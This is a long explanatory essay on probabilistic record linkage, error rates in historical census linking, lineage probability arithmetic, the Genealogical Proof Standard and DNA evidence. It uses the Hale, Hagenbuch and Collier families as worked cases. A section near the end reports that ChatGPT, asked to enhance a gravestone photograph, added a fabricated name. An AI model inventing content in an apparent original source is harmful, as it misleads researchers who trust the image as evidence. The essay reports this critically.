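The Fellegi–Sunter rule classifies each pair of records separately, so its decisions can contradict each other. Suppose the 1860 census lists two Thomas Hales of the same age and birthplace, and the 1870 census lists only one. If each pair is compared separately, each of the earlier men has a 0.96 probability of being the later one. These probabilities add up to 1.92, which is impossible if the 1870 entry describes one man. When both candidates are considered together, each man's probability falls to 0.49.

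When one record matches several in another file, a common repair is to choose the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight, but this hides any doubt about which link is right. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) gives the example of a "John Doe" born in 1990, with no day or month recorded. The other file has a John M. Doe, a John H. Doe and a John G. Doe, all born that year. If all three links have the same positive weight, the repair picks one arbitrarily, and it looks just like a well-supported link in the output.

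### Probabilities for whole sets of links

Bayesian methods start with prior probabilities and update them with evidence, as the calculation for Thomas did. In record linkage, Sadinle and others apply this to whole sets of links instead of single pairs. In each set, every record in either file is linked to one record in the other file or to none.

Suppose that each census contains two indistinguishable Thomas Hales. Call the men in 1870 A and B. With the same figures as before, and still ignoring everyone else, the possible sets are:

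| Set of links | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first man is A and the second is B | 7.63 × 7.63 = 58.2 | 0.46 |
| The first man is B and the second is A | 7.63 × 7.63 = 58.2 | 0.46 |
| Only one of the earlier men has a match (four ways) | 4 × 7.63 × 0.3 = 9.2 | 0.07 |
| Neither has a match | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | below 0.001 |

Both men are very probably in the 1870 census, but the evidence can't show which is which. A list of separate links couldn't express this well.

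Real files have far too many possible sets to list, so Sadinle's program draws sets at random, with more probable sets coming up more often. *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (Bai, Beckner and colleagues, 2023) used Sadinle's model to look for 509 survey participants in a commercial list of 18,934 people, and kept 9,000 draws. If two records are linked in 4,500 of the draws, their match probability is 0.5. A participant's probability of "no match" is the share of draws in which they have no link.

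Only 64 participants had an exact match on all four fields (first name, last name, postcode and age group). The model estimated that 196 had a match, with a 95% interval from 182 to 219. Maps made from nine of the model's draws looked much alike, so Bai and colleagues could describe where the immigrants lived without being certain about every link. A genealogist can usually tolerate less uncertainty about a link, because the question is about one particular person.

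Sadinle also shows how to turn these probabilities into decisions by assigning penalties to mistakes and undecided cases. In one version, the penalty is 1 for missing a link or linking someone who has no match, 2 for linking someone to the wrong record when the right one is also in the file, and 0.1 for leaving the case undecided. The expected penalty is then lowest if a link is made only when its probability exceeds 0.9 plus the combined probability of all other candidates.

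The lone Thomas Hale, at 0.96, passes this test. With two candidates at 0.49, neither passes, and the case stays undecided. A genealogist might think a false link does much more harm. If the penalty for a false link is at least 5, the basic threshold rises to 0.98, and even the link to the lone Thomas stays undecided.

Sadinle tried the method on two other lists of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, with 4,420 and 1,324 records. The records of relatives who died on the same day in the same place often differed only in their given names. The standard method, with the one-to-one repair, linked 1,164 of the 1,324 records in the shorter list. Adding the Fellegi–Sunter thresholds reduced this to 756. Sadinle's method linked 136 records, left 169 undecided and found no match for the other 1,019. Many of the undecided records had more than one plausible partner.

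The standard method had gone visibly wrong on these lists. Among the pairs it took to be matches, it estimated that given names agreed fully only 1.5% of the time, about the same as for non-matches. Sadinle's estimate was 69%. The comparison doesn't prove that Sadinle's links are right, because nobody knows the true links for these lists. In Sadinle's tests on artificial files, the standard method did very well when both files covered the same people, but made many false links when only a tenth of the people appeared in both.

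Bayesian linkage keeps some weaknesses of the older model. Sadinle's version still treats the fields as independent, so two brothers' records can look too much like one person's. It also assumes that nobody appears twice in the same file, but real censuses contain duplicates. Binette and Steorts mention students whom the United States census counts both at university and at their parents' home. Sadinle also found that a prior treating every possible set of links as equally likely produced more false links when few people appeared in both files.

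### Why a similarity score is not a probability

Many programs give each pair of names a similarity score between 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues used a common score called Jaro–Winkler, which measures how alike two spellings are. The surnames Zhen and Zheng score 0.96, although they are different names in Chinese. Zhen and Chen score only 0.83, and Cai and Tsai score 0.72, but each pair can be two ways of writing the same name in the Latin alphabet.

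The similarity score of 0.96 for Zhen and Zheng equals Thomas Hale's match probability only by coincidence. The score does not depend on how many people have the name, how many records the researcher searched or whether the right person is in those records at all. Two records with the name "John Smith" have a similarity of 1 and may well describe different men.

Even a score based on m and u may not be a match probability. Health Samurai's *mathematical details*, the documentation for a commercial matching product, explains that the product converts match weights to a scale from 0 to 1 without a separate prior. In effect, this gives every pair a 50% chance of being a match before the records are compared. The company tells users to treat the result as a way to rank candidates.

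A percentage beside a suggested ancestor could be any of these numbers. On Health Samurai's scale, Thomas Hale's match weight of 16.7 becomes 0.99999. If the records of two men in the 1870 census matched his equally well, both would score 0.99999, although at most one of the men could be Thomas.

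## How often are historical links wrong, and what happens when they are chained into a lineage?

The probability of 0.96 for the lone Thomas Hale depends on assumptions that researchers can check for large groups but not for Thomas himself. They do this by comparing a method's links with links they have better reason to trust. Economic historians have done much of this work because they follow millions of Americans from census to census to study income and migration. Two evaluations published a year apart in the same journal reached very different conclusions.

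### Two verdicts on automated linking

Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020), in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*, tested four linking algorithms on three sets of records:

- The birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina, which trained reviewers had tried to link by hand to the 1940 census.
- The records of 1,887 Union Army veterans, whom genealogists had linked to the 1900 census with the help of pension files, gravestones and obituaries.
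- An artificial set based on the birth certificates. The researchers removed about 15% of the boys, added typical errors to the rest and mixed in boys born in neighbouring states, so they knew every right answer.

When an algorithm disagreed with a hand link on the birth certificates, two reviewers looked at both links, mixed in with other close candidates, without knowing which was which. They could accept or reject any of them. They rejected between 15% and 37% of the algorithms' links.

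| Method | Boys linked | Links that reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand linking | 45% | 4% |
| Statistical model, strict threshold | 28% | 15% |
| Uncommon names only | 28% | 25% |
| Regression trained on these birth certificates | 52% | 29% |
| Same name after coding by sound, common names included | 42% | 32% |
| Regression trained on Iowa records | 52% | 34% |
| Statistical model, looser threshold | 46% | 37% |

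The false-link rates were 11% to 33% on the artificial records and 10% to 24% on the veterans.

Bailey and colleagues then measured how well fathers' incomes predicted their sons'. With the hand links, a father who earned 10% more had a son who earned about 2.4% more. They found that using links from common algorithms lowered this estimate by up to 29%, largely because a false link pairs a father with a stranger's son. Once they removed the false links, every method produced nearly the same estimate.

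*Automated Linking of Historical Data* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2021) concluded that automated methods perform well. Several had false-link rates below 5%. Human linkers linked more people than the stricter algorithms but also made more false links. The team included people who had built three of the four algorithms that Bailey and colleagues tested, so they knew the methods well but also had a stake in the result.

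### Why the figures differ

Error rates differ largely because some methods are stricter than others. The table lists the same statistical model at two thresholds, and the looser one raised the share of boys linked from 28% to 46% but more than doubled the share of false links. Abramitzky and colleagues found the same trade-off. An error rate below 5% for a cautious setting and one above 30% for a loose setting can therefore both be right.

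Bailey's reviewers could also see middle names, while the algorithms used only first name, last name, age and state of birth. When the middle initials on two linked records differed, the reviewers rejected at least 87% of the algorithms' links. Discarding those links cut the false-link rate of the uncommon-names method from 25% to 20%. This fits another finding by Abramitzky and colleagues, that humans and algorithms seldom disagree when they use the same details.

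Bailey's reviewers had instructions to reject any link they weren't completely certain of, so some of the "errors" may be true links with thin evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the artificial records involved no human judgement and gave similar rates. But those rates depend on the researchers' guesses about how often clerks and transcribers make each kind of mistake. For instance, they swapped first and middle names in 10% of cases and rounded a quarter of the ages to a multiple of five.

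The two studies also seem to disagree about how accurately people link records. Bailey's hand linkers had a false-link rate of about 4%, well below that of any of the algorithms. But they had about 30 hours of training, worked in independent pairs and sent disagreements to three more reviewers. Someone working alone, without a rule for when to leave a record unlinked, could easily do worse than a cautious algorithm.

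Bailey and colleagues put accuracy ahead of the number of links. They advise researchers to check a sample of links by hand, be wary of common names, and keep only the links on which several methods agree. Combining two methods lowered the false-link rate on the birth certificates to 10%, and combining twelve lowered it to 6%. They also warn against treating names that sound alike as the same name. Soundex can help a researcher find candidates, but it gives Meyer and Moore the same code. Compared with using the names as written, using Soundex to decide matches raised false-link rates by an average of 36% and found fewer true links.

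Abramitzky and colleagues are less worried, because the results of several typical analyses hardly changed when they switched between automated methods. They published their code so other researchers can make the same comparison. Stable results are good news for someone studying averages, but they don't help Thomas Hale's descendants, who need one particular link to be right. For a lineage, Bailey's preference for fewer and better links makes more sense.

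### The Census Tree

Since that exchange, the largest advance has come from family historians. FamilySearch lets users attach census entries to profiles of dead relatives in one shared tree, and a user who attaches entries from two censuses to the same profile has linked those records. Buckles, Haws and colleagues (2023), in *Breakthroughs in Historical Record Linking Using Genealogy Data*, collected over 317 million such links and trained a machine-learning model on them to find more. They added links from other projects and from FamilySearch's own software. The resulting Census Tree has over 700 million links between the American censuses of 1850 to 1940.

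Relatives know things that aren't available to an algorithm. One woman appears in successive censuses as Delila A Jenkins, Deliah M Jinkins, Minnie Sharone, Minnie Shearom and Minnie Sherman. Comparing names would not link the second entry to the third, but a descendant who knows her nickname, her marriage and the people she lived with can link them.

The Census Tree links 69% to 86% of the men who could be linked between neighbouring censuses, and 58% to 79% of the women. To check accuracy, Buckles and colleagues drew 1,000 people at random from the 1910 census, 759 of whom had a link to the 1900 census. Research assistants judged 89% to 94% of these links correct, depending on how unsure cases are counted. Among the links that FamilySearch users had made themselves, the figure was 98%.

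An average can obscure many weak links. The assistants accepted 69% to 82% of links that only one of the project's seven sources had found, compared with 94% or more of those on which at least four sources agreed. About one in six links between 1900 and 1910 was found by only one source.

Links inferred by chaining other links together were the least accurate of any source. If one link joins a man's 1900 and 1910 entries and another joins his 1910 and 1920 entries, the software infers a link from 1900 to 1920. Such inferences are the only basis for 3% of the links between 1930 and 1940 and 29% of those between 1850 and 1940.

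These accuracy figures are probably slightly too high. The assistants compared the details in the two census entries and marked a link correct if everything they could see agreed. They might have accepted a stranger with the same name, age and birthplace, especially if he lived alone. The 98% figure also describes links that users chose to make, often for families they knew, and harder cases may never have been linked.

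### Linking with language models

Older linkage software compares spellings, so it does badly when the same name appears in different forms. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, describes EnsembleLink, a program that uses language models to get around this problem. It turns each record into a line of text, then shortlists the 30 candidates closest in meaning and the 30 that share the most letter sequences. Four scoring methods rank the shortlist, and a method that often disagrees with the others gets less weight. The program doesn't need examples of correct links beforehand.

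EnsembleLink's advantage depends on the records. Dasanaike searched a million entries for North Carolina voters who had moved house, using names and birth years. Every method found nearly all of them, including Splink and another program based on Fellegi and Sunter's model. EnsembleLink did much better than the others when one record was in Russian, Arabic or Chinese and the other in English, or when someone had entered the surname as the first name, so it could help a genealogist trace emigrants.

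The two older programs still did better in one important test, in which each program used a cutoff that needed no labelled examples. Dasanaike removed the right answer for one voter in five, so the correct response for those voters was to make no link. Family historians constantly face lists that don't include the right person, as with Thomas Hale, and a program that ranks candidates will still put someone at the top.

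EnsembleLink's scores also need calibrating on a sample of known links before anyone can read them as probabilities. Its main test on historical records matched occupations in the 1940 census to a standard list of job titles, so the results don't show how often the program would wrongly link two people in a parish register.

### Transcription errors and the people they affect

Linking methods use transcripts, which may differ from what the census-taker wrote. Bailey and colleagues compared two independent transcriptions of the 1940 census, by Ancestry and FamilySearch, and found that the surname differed in 25% of records. Census-takers also made mistakes. Between two counts of St. Louis in 1880, nearly 46% of first names didn't match exactly, and 8% of birthplaces didn't match.

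Abedi, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Historical Records*, measured how such errors affect linkage. They linked typewritten biographies of Leiden University's early professors to a database of people at the university. Their algorithm was 94% accurate with hand-checked entries, but 81% accurate with entries that software had read from scans and GPT-3.5 had sorted into fields. The scanning software misread only about 1% of characters, but this introduced errors into one word in twenty, and GPT-3.5 made further mistakes sorting the text. A current model would probably sort it better. The linking algorithm was the same in both tests, so its accuracy on clean text overstated its accuracy in use.

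Errors are more common in some groups than in others. Women are the hardest large group to link, because most changed their surname at marriage. Bailey and colleagues left girls out of their test for this reason, and one of the projects that feed the Census Tree has no links for women. Immigrants whose names changed, people with common names and people census-takers missed are also harder to link. Black Americans remain under-represented in the Census Tree, although it has about 41 million links for them.

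Trees made by descendants are less likely to include people who had no children. According to the Census Tree website, among women aged 35 in 1910, 46% of those who had had children had a profile on FamilySearch, compared with 18% of those who hadn't.

These are mostly missed links, but false links follow a pattern too. In Bailey's birth certificates, false links were more common for boys whose parents had short names, which tended to go with lower incomes and less schooling. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) warn that an accurate model can still mislead when its errors follow the trait under study. They propose that experts check a random sample of cases and use it to correct the overall estimate. This works for an average wage, but it doesn't show which of a family's links are wrong. Because errors follow such patterns,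 a database that is 95% accurate overall may be far less accurate for a poor family with a common surname.

### The arithmetic of descent

Suppose that a lineage goes back eight generations and needs one identity link in each. If every link has a 0.95 probability of being right, the probability that all eight are right is:

0.95⁸ = 0.66

Each generation really needs a kinship claim as well as an identity claim, and the kinship claim can fail on its own. American censuses did not state how people in a household were related until 1880, so a boy listed under a couple in 1860 might be a nephew or stepson. With sixteen claims at 0.95, the probability falls to:

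0.95¹⁶ = 0.44

A lineage in which every single step looks convincing is then more likely than not to contain a mistake.

One weak link can do as much damage as many small doubts. Seven links at 0.98 and one at 0.55 give:

0.98⁷ × 0.55 = 0.48

An overall probability on its own doesn't show a researcher which links to investigate next. In the lineage with one weak link, new evidence that raised that link's probability to 0.95 would raise the overall probability to 0.82. In the lineage with eight links at 0.95, making one of them certain would raise the overall probability only from 0.66 to 0.70.

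Here is what some of the measured accuracy rates would give over eight links:

| Links | Accuracy of one link | Eight links all right |
|---|---|---|
| Made by FamilySearch users | 98% | 85% |
| Census Tree, higher estimate | 94% | 61% |
| Census Tree, lower estimate | 89% | 39% |
| Bailey's best single algorithm | 85% | 27% |
| Bailey's worst single algorithm | 63% | 2% |

These are illustrations. A careful genealogist uses wills, deeds and neighbours as well as census entries, and should do better than an algorithm that compares only four details. But accuracy measured on twentieth-century American records may not apply to parish records from the 1700s.

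### Where the wrong link falls

If one link in a lineage is false, every ancestor above it generally has to be removed. Robert's parents stayed in Thomas Garside's tree only because the two possible fathers were brothers. The research on the removed ancestors may be excellent, and nothing further up the line will reveal the mistake, because those records really do fit together.

A wrong link does more damage the closer it is to the present. In a complete tree of eight generations, which has 510 ancestors, misidentifying the father invalidates 255 of them, while misidentifying someone in the eighth generation affects only that person. A researcher with limited time should therefore check the most recent doubtful link first, although the older ones usually look more doubtful.

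Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is estimated assuming that the links below it are right. If someone has judged each link separately, multiplying is correct only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. The probability that eight links at 0.95 are all right could then be anywhere from 0.60, if no two errors ever occur together, to 0.95, if all the errors always occur together.

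Errors in a family tree tend to occur together because they have common causes. One transcriber may have misread the same surname throughout a register. A search site may hold records from only one of the two parishes where the family lived, so its users never see rival candidates from the other. A researcher who hopes to reach a *Mayflower* passenger may accept weak evidence at every step. If each link still has a 0.95 chance of being correct, this clustering makes a completely correct line more likely than multiplying the probabilities suggests. But the common causes are also a reason to doubt the 0.95. If the true figure is 0.85, multiplying across eight links gives 0.27 instead of 0.66.

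### Why copied trees add nothing

Agreement between family trees is evidence only if the people who made them reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a link has a 50% probability, and a competent researcher who studies the original records would accept it 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If one such researcher accepts it, the odds triple and the probability rises to 75%. If a second accepts it independently, the probability rises to 90%. But someone who copies the first tree will agree with it whether it is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 75% no matter how many people copy it.

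Copying isn't always visible. According to the Census Tree website, users most often attach a record to a profile because FamilySearch's software suggested it. The software is designed to make suggestions that are right at least 95% of the time, and no automatic process checks the links afterwards. Many users correct each other's mistakes, but two strangers who accept the same wrong suggestion will look like independent sources.

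The seven sources in the Census Tree overlap in the same way. Its machine-learning model was trained on the users' links, many of which began as suggestions from the website. Buckles and colleagues found that links with more sources were more often correct, so agreement among the sources is some evidence for a link, but weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate investigations would be.

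### Documented and biological descent

A lineage that follows the records correctly may still not be biological. When a baptism register names Robert Garside as Thomas's father, it records what the parents told the clergyman. Robert may have been Thomas's legal father and raised him without being his biological father. Geneticists use the term "misattributed paternity" for cases where people wrongly believe that a man is the biological father.

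Recorded fathers who were not the biological father are less common than popular stories suggest. In *A Historical-Genetic Reconstruction of Human Extra-Pair Paternity*, Larmuseau and colleagues (2019) tested 513 pairs of men in Belgium and the Netherlands. According to records, the men in each pair shared an ancestor in the direct male line, so they should have had nearly the same Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. From the mismatches, the researchers estimated that between 0.4% and 5.9% of children had a different biological father, depending on the family's circumstances, with the highest rate among poor families in crowded cities in the late nineteenth century.

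Assuming the documents name the right men, a misattributed paternity rate of 0.4% per generation leaves a 97% probability that a line of eight generations of fathers is biological throughout. At 1% the probability is 92%, and at 5.9% it is 61%. Uncertainty about the records lowers these probabilities further. At the 1% rate, a line with a 66% probability of being right on paper has about a 61% probability of being both right on paper and biological.

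DNA can also reveal errors in family trees. Buckles and colleagues cite a study by Kaplanis and colleagues (2018), which compared trees on a similar genealogy website with users' DNA. The mismatch rate was about 0.3% per generation in the female line and 1.9% in the male line. Both figures include mistakes in the trees. Since people are seldom wrong about who gave birth to a child, most of the difference is probably misattributed paternity. The low rate in the female line suggests that some family historians link records far more accurately than the 0.95 accuracy in the examples above, though people who take DNA tests and publish their trees may well be more careful than most.

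## What do genealogists require before they call a relationship proved?

Genealogists usually judge whether the case for a link amounts to proof, rather than scoring it numerically. In the United States, they usually apply the Genealogical Proof Standard, which comes from the Board for Certification of Genealogists. The standard covers claims about identity, kinship and the events of a person's life, and a conclusion must meet all five of its parts.

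### The five parts

Russell (2025), a genealogist with a law degree, explains the purpose of each part in a guide to DNA evidence.

1. *Reasonably exhaustive research.* The researcher consults a wide range of good sources, so that an unseen record is less likely to overturn the answer. This rules out accepting the first Thomas Hale who turns up in a search.
2. *Complete and accurate source citations.* Other people must be able to repeat the research. This rules out "family papers" as a source, and Gemini's references for Francis Beaton's will would have failed as soon as anyone looked them up.
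3. *Thorough analysis and correlation.* The researcher judges how far to trust each record and compares it with the others. This rules out counting documents as if they were votes.
4. *Resolution of conflicting evidence.* If a record contradicts the conclusion, the researcher has to show why it is wrong or why it concerns somebody else. Until then the relationship is unproved, however much evidence supports it. This rules out leaving the awkward record out.
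5. *A soundly written conclusion based on the strongest evidence.* Writing out the reasoning exposes any step that depends on bias or wishful thinking. This rules out a bare name and date on a chart.

An AI assistant can easily write something that looks like the fifth part without having done the other four.

### Why genealogists gave up "preponderance of the evidence"

American civil courts decide most cases on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. According to Selberg's *Evidence Standards in Genealogical Research* (2010), a lawyer and genealogist named Stevenson proposed the phrase as an improvement on genealogists' older habit of treating any written record from the time as proof. Genealogists adopted the phrase, but in practice they required something closer to "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter legal test. Through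 the 1980s and 1990s, researchers confused the legal and genealogical meanings. The Board dropped the phrase in 1997 and published its own standard in 2000.

The Board explains that accumulating evidence does not always produce proof. As with Thomas Hale, a narrow search may find only one candidate, with all the evidence found so far in his favour. He would pass a test that only weighs that evidence, but fail one that also considers whether the search was broad enough.

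The legal test is also far too weak for a lineage. If each of eight links only just passes, with a probability of 0.51, the probability that all eight are right is:

0.51⁸ = 0.005

The Board's standard, in the 2000 text that Selberg reprints, still doesn't require proof "beyond the shadow of a doubt". Under it, nobody can discredit a conclusion merely by objecting that "something else could have happened". But statements about ancestors are never final, and genealogists re-examine them when new evidence or a flaw in the reasoning appears.

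### Sources, information and evidence

The third part of the standard, analysis, relies on three categories that Evidence Explained's *QuickLesson 17* distinguishes: the source (the document or other container), the information in it, and the evidence a researcher draws from that information.

| What the researcher sorts | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Original | A parish register, or a good image of it |
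| | Derivative | A transcript, translation or database made from the register |
| | Authored | A family history that draws on many earlier sources |
| Information | First-hand | A wedding date from the clergyman who performed the ceremony |
| | Second-hand | The same date from a grandchild |
| | Undetermined | An age in a census, when nobody knows who answered the door |
| Evidence | Direct | A baptism entry that names the child's parents |
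| | Indirect | An age and a birthplace that together fit the baptism |
| | Negative | A father's will that leaves out a son it should have mentioned |

FamilySearch's *Analyzing Evidence a Research Game Changer* warns that a record can pick up new errors each time it is copied. An assistant's transcript of a will is therefore a derivative source, even if the researcher photographed the will.

One document can contain several classes of information. A death certificate may give a date of death supplied by a doctor who was present and a date of birth guessed by a son-in-law. Whether evidence is direct or indirect depends on the question. Thomas Garside's baptism entry is direct evidence of who the baby's parents were, but only indirect evidence of who the weaver's parents were.

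These classes help a researcher decide what to ask about a record, but they don't determine whether to believe it. Evidence Explained's *Source Analysis 101* makes this point about sources. For example, a clergyman can write the wrong name in an original register, and a later historian can correct it.

### When was Andreas Hagenbuch born?

Most Americans named Hagenbuch descend from Andreas Hagenbuch, who landed in Philadelphia in 1737. Andrew Hagenbuch, a descendant who researches the family with his father Mark, set out the evidence for Andreas's birth date in *Andreas Hagenbuch's Debatable Birthdate* (2018).

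In 1884, Andreas's great-grandson Enoch wrote a family history that gave Andreas's birth date as 19 April 1711. A longer version of the history has 29 April. Older genealogy books have 11 April, and the family could not find where that date came from. But a Lutheran church record from Grossgartach in Württemberg shows that an Andreas Hagenbuch was born on 15 March 1715 and baptised the next day. His parents were Hans Michael and Christina.

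The church record is a much stronger class of source because it dates from the time of the birth, while Enoch was writing about 170 years later. But Enoch was certainly writing about the immigrant, and the church record may describe another Andreas, so the dates conflict only if the two are the same man.

Two more records help answer it. On 26 April 1737, an Andreas Hagenbuch, son of the late Hans Michael, married Maria Magdalena Schmutz in the same part of Germany. Later that year, the passenger list of the *Charming Nancy* included Andreas Hagenbuch and his wife Magdalena. The marriage entry matches the baptism on the father's name and the passenger list on the wife's name, so it connects the baby to the immigrant.

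Andrew and Mark Hagenbuch had three objections to 1715:

- Enoch was born less than 30 years after Andreas died, and the family probably had Bibles with the dates written in them.
- Andreas's eldest son, Henry, was supposedly born in 1736 to an earlier wife called Catherine. A man born in March 1715 would have married unusually young for that time.
- The family reused names constantly. Andreas had a son and three grandsons called John, so there could easily have been two Andreases.

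Andrew Hagenbuch began the article expecting to defend 1711 but ended up accepting 1715, partly because Enoch made other mistakes that the family could check. For instance, Enoch named the wrong youngest son and dated the ship's arrival to June instead of the autumn.

This deals with the first objection reasonably well, but Enoch's mistakes have no bearing on whether there were two Andreases. The marriage entry is the best answer to that objection. A stronger case would include a search of the parish registers for another Andreas of about the same age, which the article does not mention.

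Later evidence refuted the second objection. In *Henry Hagenbuch’s Revised Birth and Death*, Andrew Hagenbuch describes checking Henry's dates after a reader's message in 2021. A bronze plaque in the cemetery gives Henry's life as 20 January 1736 to 20 April 1803. But at the first court hearing about his estate, in August 1805, he was described as having "lately" died, and a librarian's letter reported that the cemetery's records gave his death as 20 April 1805, at the age of 67 years and 4 months. Counting back gives a birth date of 20 December 1737.

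The 1928 plaque probably took its dates from a 1914 county history, which gives 1803 in one volume and 1805 in another. Andrew Hagenbuch suspects that somebody misread a worn 5 on the gravestone as a 3, then calculated the birth date from the wrong year. The plaque is a derivative source, although it looks like an original record because it is bronze and stands near the grave.

The new date puts Henry's birth about eight months after the 1737 wedding, and *Exploring Henry Hagenbuch's Family* now names Maria Magdalena as his mother. The change means Andreas need not have married before he was 21, and it removes a major reason for believing in Catherine.

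### How Google, ChatGPT and Claude answered

In *What Is All This Nonsense?* (2026), Andrew Hagenbuch asked Google's AI summaries, ChatGPT and Claude a few questions about the family. His test was informal, and he did not report which versions he used.

Google's first answer for Andreas's birth was 11 April 1711, the date for which the family had found no source, with 1715 as an alternative. A second Google search reversed the order. ChatGPT gave 15 March 1715 and described the church record, including the parents' names. Claude reported both years and favoured 1715 because the more recent research on the family's website used that year.

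ChatGPT's answer was the most complete, but none of the answers shows an assistant weighing the conflict as a genealogist would. ChatGPT's summary of the church record did not address whether the baby was the immigrant. Claude disclosed the conflict and its source for the later date, but relied on the website's conclusion. Because the website is a leading source on this family, an assistant's agreement with it adds little independent support.

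The three also disagreed about how many children Andreas had. Google and ChatGPT answered 12, and Claude answered 11, which Andrew Hagenbuch marked wrong. Claude's explanation subtracted one child on the grounds that no primary source supports the claim that Andreas had three wives. Hagenbuch agreed about the wives but called the answer flawed.

The records leave it unclear whether Andreas Hagenbuch had eleven or twelve children. His will, which the family published in translation as *Andreas Hagenbuch’s Last Will and Testament*, names eleven. *Rethinking Andreas Hagenbuch’s Family* also names eleven but mentions "twelve children" at the end. The twelfth may be an Andreas junior listed on WikiTree, a shared online family tree. He paid taxes in the family's township in 1767, but WikiTree lists his date and place of birth as questionable.

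Claude's number therefore agrees with the will, but its reasoning was poor. Doubt about a wife isn't a reason to exclude a child, because the child could have had a different mother. The best-supported answer is that the will names eleven children and there may have been a twelfth. A test that accepts only "12" would mark that answer wrong.

ChatGPT also misidentified one of Andreas's grandsons, born in 1785, as a great-grandson. Claude made the same mistake but corrected it within the same answer. When ChatGPT "enhanced" a blurred photograph of Jacob Mosser's gravestone, it added the name Sarah Nichols, putting a fabrication on what looks like an original source.

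*What Is All This Nonsense?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT put Andreas on the *St. Andrew Galley*, which reached Philadelphia at about the same time as the *Charming Nancy*. The two ships' captains were brothers. Articles by the same writer disagree on when the *Charming Nancy* arrived, with one giving 18 September and another 8 October. Anyone who tests an assistant on family history therefore has to check the reference answers as carefully as the assistant's.

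### Three kinds of gap

Research often finds no record, and it matters why. For example, the 1850 and 1860 US censuses listed most enslaved people only by age, sex and colour, under the name of the person who held them. The 1870 census, taken after emancipation, was the first to name most of them.

Collier (2026), in *Don’t Fall into This Genetic Genealogy Trap!*, describes his research on one such family. His great-grandmother Sarah was born in 1852 on Squire Boone Partee's plantation in Panola County, Mississippi. Someone looking for a girl like Sarah before 1870 could face three different gaps:

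- *Nobody has searched the record.* When a slaveholder died, the inventory of his property often named the people he held. Such an inventory may survive in a courthouse without being in any online index. The remedy is to look.
- *The record is lost.* A fire may have destroyed the courthouse and the inventory with it. The researcher can look for a copy, or for a different record that named the same people, such as a deed or a mortgage.
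- *Nobody recorded the person.* If the census-taker wrote only "female, 8", no amount of searching in that census will produce a name. An entry that fits her age and sex may be hers, but it could equally describe another girl on the plantation.

An online search that finds nothing looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the collection covers, which records survive and what the clerks normally wrote down. An assistant that reports "no record exists" after one search has assumed all of these facts.

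The third gap also makes invention tempting, because a tree with a name in every box looks better than one with "a girl, aged 8". The census doesn't give her name, so it would have to come from somewhere else.

### When silence counts as evidence

Evidence Explained's *Negative Evidence vs. Negative Findings* classifies a failed search as a negative *finding*, which becomes evidence only if the record should have contained what the genealogist was looking for. It rejects some genealogists' practice of calling any failed search "negative evidence".

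Evidence Explained's *Negative Evidence* uses the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that didn't bark in the night. Holmes could conclude that the thief was no stranger because he knew the dog would have barked at one. Similarly, genealogists can draw a conclusion from missing information only if they know the record would normally include it.

By this rule, the absence of Sarah's name from the 1860 census is not evidence about her, because the census would not have listed her by name even if she had been there.

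Andreas Hagenbuch's will is a better example of a meaningful omission because Andreas accounted for his children with great care. He explained that Michael and Christian would get nothing further because he had already sold them land on good terms, and that Henry and Catharina would have no share of the remainder. He also left money to two grandchildren. The will should have mentioned any other living son, so the omission is real evidence against a twelfth child who was alive in 1785.

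Absence from the will is weak evidence against a son who had already died. However, WikiTree cites deeds from 1794 that name an Andrew Hagenbuch as a neighbour, alongside a Christian and a John. The deeds count against an earlier death only if this Andrew was Andreas junior, in which case his absence from the will needs another explanation.

Genealogists once took Anna Barbara for the eldest child because the same will names her first, and parents usually listed their children from oldest to youngest. *Anna Barbara Hagenbuch* points out that she comes first only because of a clause letting her mother give her extra money on account of her poor health. Her own bequest comes last, which suggests that she was the youngest. Her estimated birth date moved from about 1734 to 1764 or 1765 without any new document.

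### What DNA can and cannot add

DNA can show that two living people share an ancestor even if no document names that ancestor, which makes it especially useful for families like Collier's. It has also become hard to leave out of a proof. Russell reports that in 2014 the *National Genealogical Society Quarterly*, a leading American journal, declined a paper because its conclusion needed DNA support and had none. The Board added seven standards on DNA in 2019, according to its page on *Genealogy Standards*.

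Russell also argues that DNA alone cannot answer even the simplest genealogical question. A test measures how much DNA two people share, and a given amount usually fits several relationships. The test doesn't identify their common ancestor or show which Thomas Hale the census-taker met. DNA can't help with some questions at all, and others would require tests that relatives refuse to take or that cost too much.

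Collier combined DNA with other evidence to investigate who Sarah's father was. Family stories had led him to suspect Prince Edwards, a man held by a neighbouring slaveholder. Older relatives also knew Prince's daughter Harriet as a blood relation. Collier then found that his mother shared DNA with many descendants of Peter Edwards. She shared between 38 and 181 centimorgans, a unit for lengths of DNA, with seven of Peter's great-grandchildren. Further research convinced him that Peter and Prince were full brothers and that Prince was Sarah's father. The family stories pointed to Prince rather than Peter, which a Y-chromosome match alone could not have done, because brothers have nearly the same Y chromosome.

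He also uses a partly hypothetical case to show how such matches can mislead. A man he calls Andrew Doe shares DNA with Collier's mother and with several of Peter's descendants, so he appears to be an Edwards. But those descendants all come from Peter's first wife, Louisa Hibbler, and Andrew's great-great-grandfather was her brother. Andrew is related to Peter's descendants through Louisa and to Collier's mother through another family, the Reeds. The DNA results were accurate, but the conclusion about the Edwards line was wrong. Collier found the mistake by extending Andrew's family tree, which had gone back only to his grandparents.

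A missing DNA match, like a missing record, counts against a relationship only when a match would be expected. First cousins should share a substantial amount of DNA, so if two supposed first cousins share none, something in the tree is wrong. Fourth cousins often share no detectable DNA, so the lack of a match between them means very little.

### Proof by argument and proof by probability

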